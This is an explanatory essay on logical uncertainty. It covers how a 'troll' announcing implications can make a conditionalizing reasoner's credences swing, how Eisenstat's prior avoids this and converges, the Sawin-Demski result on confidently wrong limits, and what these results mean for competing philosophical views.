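The reasoner's credence in X falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The announcement gives it no good reason to doubt X, since T is true whether or not X is. But the reasoner doesn't know that T is a theorem, and learns only that X implies something it considers implausible. Demski compares this to learning about the Banach-Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption about infinite sets, implies that someone could cut a solid ball into a few pieces and reassemble them as two balls of the original size. A mathematician who finds that hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom.

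To raise the credence in X, the troll lowers the credence in "not X" by the same method. The four conditions still hold after each announcement, so the troll can keep raising or lowering the credence. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a remote digit of pi is a 7. At a credence of 1/10, the odds are 1/9 and the ticket is worth $1. Five announcements against the 7 reduce the odds to at most 1/288 and the ticket's value to less than four cents. Starting from the same odds, ten announcements in favour of the 7 would raise the value to at least $9.91.

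The troll can also keep a credence swinging for ever by working in rounds. In round n, the troll takes the first n sentences whose credences are still strictly between 0 and 1, and pushes each in turn below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n. Some sentences must keep credences strictly between 0 and 1 through every round. Otherwise, a program could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. It would only have to wait for each credence to reach 0 or 1, since a theorem never reaches 0 and a refutable sentence never reaches 1.

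### Whether the troll matters

Demski argues that the troll can manipulate the reasoner's beliefs even about sentences that a proof will settle later, like the one about the digit of pi. Until the reasoner sees the proof, the troll can make those beliefs as wrong as it likes. This is a problem even if it doesn't matter what the reasoner believes about sentences that no proof will ever settle.

The troll stands for any order of proofs that keeps a reasoner's beliefs swinging, including the order in which the reasoner's own search happens to find them. A reasoner that finds its own proofs would avoid outside trolls but could still have this problem. Demski is less worried about outsiders than about whether mathematicians are "trolling themselves".

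Demski's follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, shows that predicting the troll's announcements, so that hearing them should make little difference, is no defence against a very simple troll. This troll goes through all the theorems of arithmetic and announces "if X then T" for each theorem T. The announcements leave the weight on "not X" unchanged, but the weight on X shrinks towards the total weight of the worlds where X and every theorem are true. That total is zero because those worlds are all correct assignments, so credence in X approaches 0. The troll needs no knowledge of the reasoner, who may have far more computing power than the troll.

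Demski first proved a version of the theorem for a reasoner who conditionalizes on "T is provable" instead of on T, and who is certain that whatever is provable is true. The troll can still push this reasoner's credences up and down for a wide class of sentences, so the problem doesn't depend on confusing truth with provability.

The theorem depends on one-sided announcements. Someone who announces both "if X then T" and "if not X then T" has in effect announced T, and the odds on X then change only if T's credibility given X differs from its credibility given not X. A commenter on Demski's post asks what condition on the order of proofs would keep a credence within a narrower range. The post doesn't provide one.

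### Why anyone would conditionalize on proofs

Most earlier methods for logical uncertainty did not update on proofs by conditionalizing. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* observes that they had one rule for learning a sentence and another for learning a proof of it. Demski's random theory is one such method. In the earlier example, its process drew from A, B, "A and B" and their negations with equal probability, which gave credence 9/16 to A and 1/3 to "A and B". Conditionalizing on A raises the credence in "A and B" to (1/3)/(9/16) = 16/27, or about 0.59. But if the process starts with A as an axiom, the next draw that settles "A and B" is equally likely to make it true or false, so its credence is 1/2. Conditionalizing gives the higher credence because A is often true in this process only as a consequence of "A and B" having been drawn first.

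Demski gives a practical reason for wanting a single rule. If an agent can foresee that its later credences will depart from its present conditional credences, it expects to do worse by its own standards, so it will want to rewrite itself to conditionalize. Pettigrew uses the same kind of argument to support superconditioning, arguing that a person who plans to respond differently exposes herself to a sure loss.

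Christiano's "paradox of ignorance" is another reason. In it, two agents learn about a generalisation by watching a machine check it number by number. The more powerful agent has already worked out the small cases, so it has to wait for the machine to reach the large, slow ones. The weaker agent can learn quickly from many small cases. This gives the weaker agent an advantage unless working out a case raises credence in the generalisation as much as watching the machine do it. *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1* notes that making the two increases equal is harder than it sounds.

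Conditionalizing also guarantees that confirming a known consequence of X never lowers the credence in X. If X implies S, the credence in X given S is the credence in X divided by the credence in S, and dividing by a number no greater than 1 can't make it smaller. A later post, *The Two-Update Problem*, calls a similar property monotonicity and treats it as a weaker requirement for methods that keep two rules.

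### Eisenstat's prior

In January 2018, *An Untrollable Mathematician* presented a prior by Sam Eisenstat that keeps conditionalization and can't be trolled in Demski's sense. It uses Demski's random process, in which every sentence has some chance of being drawn, except that the process now discards a drawn sentence only if truth tables alone show that it contradicts the sentences already kept.

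The difference comes from how the reasoner learns. Eisenstat treats the random sequence as a model of the order in which proofs arrive. When a proof of S arrives as the nth announcement, the reasoner conditionalizes on "the nth sentence in the sequence is S" rather than just on S. Its new credence in X is the probability that the process keeps X if it continues from the sentences announced so far.

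This also removes the difference between the two rules, because conditionalizing on "the first sentence is A" has the same effect as starting the process with A as an axiom. In the example above, both give "A and B" a credence of 1/2.

Suppose each draw picks X with probability 0.1, "not X" with 0.1, a theorem T1 and its negation with 0.2 each, T2 and its negation with 0.1 each, and so on, halving each time. The chance of drawing anything else is negligible. At first, X and the T sentences are independent, each with credence 1/2. After a troll announces "if X then T1", the first draw among X, T1 and their negations is X with probability 1/6, "not X" with 1/6, T1 with 1/3 and "not T1" with 1/3. Drawing T1 leaves X with an even chance, and drawing either negation makes X false, so the credence in X is 1/6 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3. The table compares the two ways of learning as the troll goes on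 to T2, T3 and T4.

| Announcements of the form "if X then T" | Credence in X after conditionalizing on their truth | Credence in X under Eisenstat's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| No limit | approaches 0 | approaches 0.20 |

The credence in X stops falling because the next draw may still be X, however many implications the troll announces. As long as truth tables and the announcements leave X open, the credence stays between the probability of drawing X, which is 0.1 here, and 1 minus the probability of drawing "not X".

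### Why the credences converge

These limits stop a troll from pushing a credence to 0 or 1, but they don't show that the credence converges. Eisenstat proves that it does, and a commenter on the post gives a simpler version of the main step. Suppose each draw has a 0.01 chance of picking X, and take a finite set of sentences that includes X and is large enough that each draw has only a 0.0001 chance of picking a sentence outside it. If nothing else in the set settles X first, there is a 100/101 chance that the process draws X before any sentence outside the set. Sentences outside the set can therefore change the credence in X by only about one percentage point.

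The set has only finitely many combinations of true and false, so the announcements can exclude combinations only finitely many times. After the last exclusion, the credence in X never again moves by more than about one percentage point. Choosing a larger set can make this bound arbitrarily small, so the credence converges.

The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears, not on their order. If the reasoner eventually hears every theorem of arithmetic, the limiting credences are coherent and assign 1 to every theorem. They match those Demski's original process yields when it starts with the axioms of arithmetic. A program can compute the reasoner's credence in any sentence at every stage, to any accuracy. This is possible because checking for contradictions with truth tables always finishes, and the sentence or its negation is almost certain to come up by a time the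 program can work out in advance.

Eisenstat's prior therefore shows that the oscillation in *Embedded Agency* is avoidable. Like every computable prior, it gives zero weight to the correct assignments, but it still converges. The trolling theorem doesn't apply because the reasoner conditionalizes on more than the truth of the proved theorem, which violates the fourth condition.

### What the prior gives up

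Eisenstat's prior keeps truth-functional omniscience. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) points out that this rules out uncertainty about long, difficult formulas built from connectives, even though people are clearly uncertain about them.

The limits on manipulation are also very weak for most sentences. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn account of the result, notes that the drawing probabilities must add up to 1. Fewer than 100 sentences can therefore have a drawing probability above 0.01. A troll may be able to move the credence in any other sentence below 0.01, above 0.99, or both. In the version of Demski's process that Hahn describes, the drawing probability is proportional to 2 to the power of minus the sentence's length, so the credence in a sentence of 40 symbols would have a lower limit of roughly one in a trillion.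 The theorem guarantees that the swings eventually stop, but it allows wide ones for a very long time.

Another comment calls the defence "a bit cheaty", because Eisenstat's reasoner never revises its model of how announcements arise. However many implications a troll announces against X, the reasoner still treats the next announcement as a fresh draw from the original distribution. If someone draws balls from a pit and shows you only the blue ones, you should come to expect another blue ball without concluding that the pit contains few red ones. A discussion at MIRI had suggested this kind of defence to Demski, in which a reasoner who understood how the troll selects proofs would not need to change its beliefs much on seeing them.

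For the same reason, it can't learn to trust a reliable source. Logical inductors can learn to trust a program that keeps printing theorems, and so believe its latest output before anyone has proved it. *Further Progress* tries to give Eisenstat's prior a similar ability by drawing random programs as constraints. Each program accepts or rejects lists of sentences within a time limit, and the reasoner drops any program that rejects the sentences it has already been given. If the remaining programs disagree about whether S or "not S" should come next, the reasoner divides its credence between the two according to the programs' weights. The post offers no proof that this works, and an update to it describes one difficulty. Some useful constraints can eventually reject both S and "not S", so the reasoner would expect even a constraint that had always held to fail at some point.

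### A limit that is confidently wrong

Convergence doesn't guarantee that the limiting credence is a good one. Will Sawin and Demski proved a result about this at a workshop in 2013, and MIRI published it in 2014. It concerns two forms of statement. In the first, every number passes some test that a program can carry out, as in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the second, for every number there is another that stands in some checkable relation to it, as in the claim that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

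No program can check every instance of a statement of the first form, but a reasoner might hope to grow more confident in the statement as more instances pass. Sawin and Demski proved that if a program's credences meet some plausible coherence conditions and approach 1 for every true statement of the first form, then its credences in some true statements of the second form approach values arbitrarily close to 0.

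To see why, let G be the self-referring sentence "on infinitely many days, the program's credence in G is below one in a million". G has the second form because it means that after every day there is a later day when the credence is that low.

Suppose G is false. Then after some day, the program's credence in G never falls below one in a million. The statement that it never does so after that particular day has the first form and is true, so credence in the statement approaches 1. But the statement implies that G is false, so credence in G approaches 0 and must fall below one in a million after that day, which is a contradiction. G is therefore true, which means that credence in G is below one in a million on infinitely many days. If it converges, its limit is at most one in a million. The same argument works for any other threshold.

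Logical inductors and Eisenstat's reasoner avoid this result because neither approaches certainty about a true generalisation that has no proof. Eisenstat's reasoner keeps its credence in such a generalisation below 1 by at least the probability of drawing the generalisation's negation. A computable reasoner can have the growing confidence that Hutter and colleagues wanted only if it also becomes almost certain of some falsehoods, or if its beliefs fail to converge or are incoherent in the limit.

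### A better prior or a different rule

Eisenstat responds to the trolling theorem by keeping conditionalization but changing the prior and what the reasoner conditionalizes on. Logical induction instead updates its prices each day without conditionalization. Its convergence theorem holds for every computable order of proofs, so a troll that chooses proofs by a computable rule can't keep a price swinging for ever. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine the limiting price of a sentence that no proof settles, so it doesn't guarantee, as Eisenstat's prior does, that different orders of proof lead to the same limit. But logical induction covers patterns and frequencies that Eisenstat's prior misses, and *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still calls it the gold standard for logical uncertainty.

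Anyone who drops conditionalization must answer the argument that an agent without it would rewrite itself to restore it. Demski offers an answer in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, a post that retracts part of his own case for conditionalizing on proofs. He distinguishes two ways an agent can endorse its later beliefs. It "Bayes-endorses" them if they match its present credences conditional on the evidence it will have seen. It "plan-endorses" them if it approves of the plans it will make based on them. An agent plan-endorses its later beliefs if it defers to its later self, meaning that its present credence in X, given that its later credence in X will be p, is p.

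Suppose a woman plans to spend tomorrow working on a hard proof. She may be willing to adopt whatever credence she ends up with, even though she can't say now how each possible line of the proof would change it. To know that, she would have to work through those lines today. If she could predict exactly how she would react to each line, and trusted that reaction, then deferring to it would require her present credence conditional on that line to match the one she predicts. But a reasoner who is uncertain about logic often can't predict her reactions this way.

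This also weakens the argument from sure loss. Pettigrew's bookmaker chooses his bets using the exact credences a person plans to adopt. He can't do that to someone who plans to follow a method without knowing what credences it will produce, unless he can run the method himself. Demski's distinction shows only that an agent can follow such a method without wanting to rewrite itself. Showing that the method is reliable requires something like the convergence theorems.

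Conditionalization also looks better to the agent using it than it is. In *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* Demski observes that an agent who conditionalizes on proofs gives probability zero to the way things actually are. It doesn't expect the troll to succeed, and would attribute each success to luck. Good's theorem about free information, on which Hacking and Pettigrew rely, applies to the troll's announcements, but it concerns only what the agent expects by its own credences. It doesn't guarantee that someone who hears a long list of true theorems will make better decisions.

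### What each position can take from these results

On the view that every world must obey all of logic, these problems can't arise, because every theorem has credence 1 from the start and no proof can change any credence. But no program can compute such credences for arithmetic, so the view doesn't help us judge which methods of learning from proofs are safe.

The trolling theorem is the biggest problem for the compromise that makes worlds obey the connectives but lets them be wrong about what can be proved, because the theorem covers exactly that kind of prior. Garber can answer that his calculator has only finitely many atoms. Each new theorem then removes some of a finite number of worlds, so the credences can change only finitely many times, and the order of learning doesn't affect their final values. The troll needs an endless supply of new theorems. But the credences could again swing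 forever if the scientist keeps adding atoms, and Demski's version of the theorem, which is about provability, suggests that replacing a theorem with a sentence like "H entails E" doesn't prevent this.

Pettigrew's account has the same protection, because the people he describes have credences in a limited number of sentences. But someone who stops thinking halfway through a list of theorems can still end up with a credence that depends more on the order of the list than on the question. Superconditioning permits this because it specifies how she should respond to each discovery without requiring her to consider how she came to make it.

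If any assignment may count as a world, even trivial truths about "or" can drive credences up and down, so whether they settle depends heavily on the weights. Eisenstat's prior shows that a well-chosen prior can learn from proofs and converge, but it gives no weight to assignments that break the truth tables, so it isn't evidence that such weight helps. *Further Progress* suggests that a reasoner could begin without the full truth tables and learn them as constraints, but this is exactly the case where constraints that reject both S and "not S" cause difficulty.

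Skipper and Bjerring's original model avoids swings in a less attractive way, because reasoning never lowers the credence in an ordinary sentence, and a credence that never falls must converge. Removing worlds that contain explicit contradictions would repair the model but would also allow credences to fall.

Elga and Rayo's model of Dr Watson starts with the same independent credences of 1/2 that caused trouble in the simplest case. The trick used there does not work on Watson, because attending to A, B and "A or B" gives him the whole truth table at once, which leaves his credence in A at 1/2. His credence in Moriarty's sentence also stops moving once he has analysed it into its simplest parts. Analysing truths of arithmetic has no such end point, so the model would need something more to protect him from a troll with an endless supply of theorems.

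The results give most support to the view that beliefs need to obey logic only in the limit. Defenders of this view had already stopped requiring each day's credences to be an average over worlds, and the trolling theorem is a reason not to restore that requirement while learning by plain conditionalization. This argument is limited by Eisenstat's prior, whose credences are an average over classical worlds every day and still converge. Unlike logical induction, though, Eisenstat's prior does not let a reasoner learn from patterns in the proofs it has seen.
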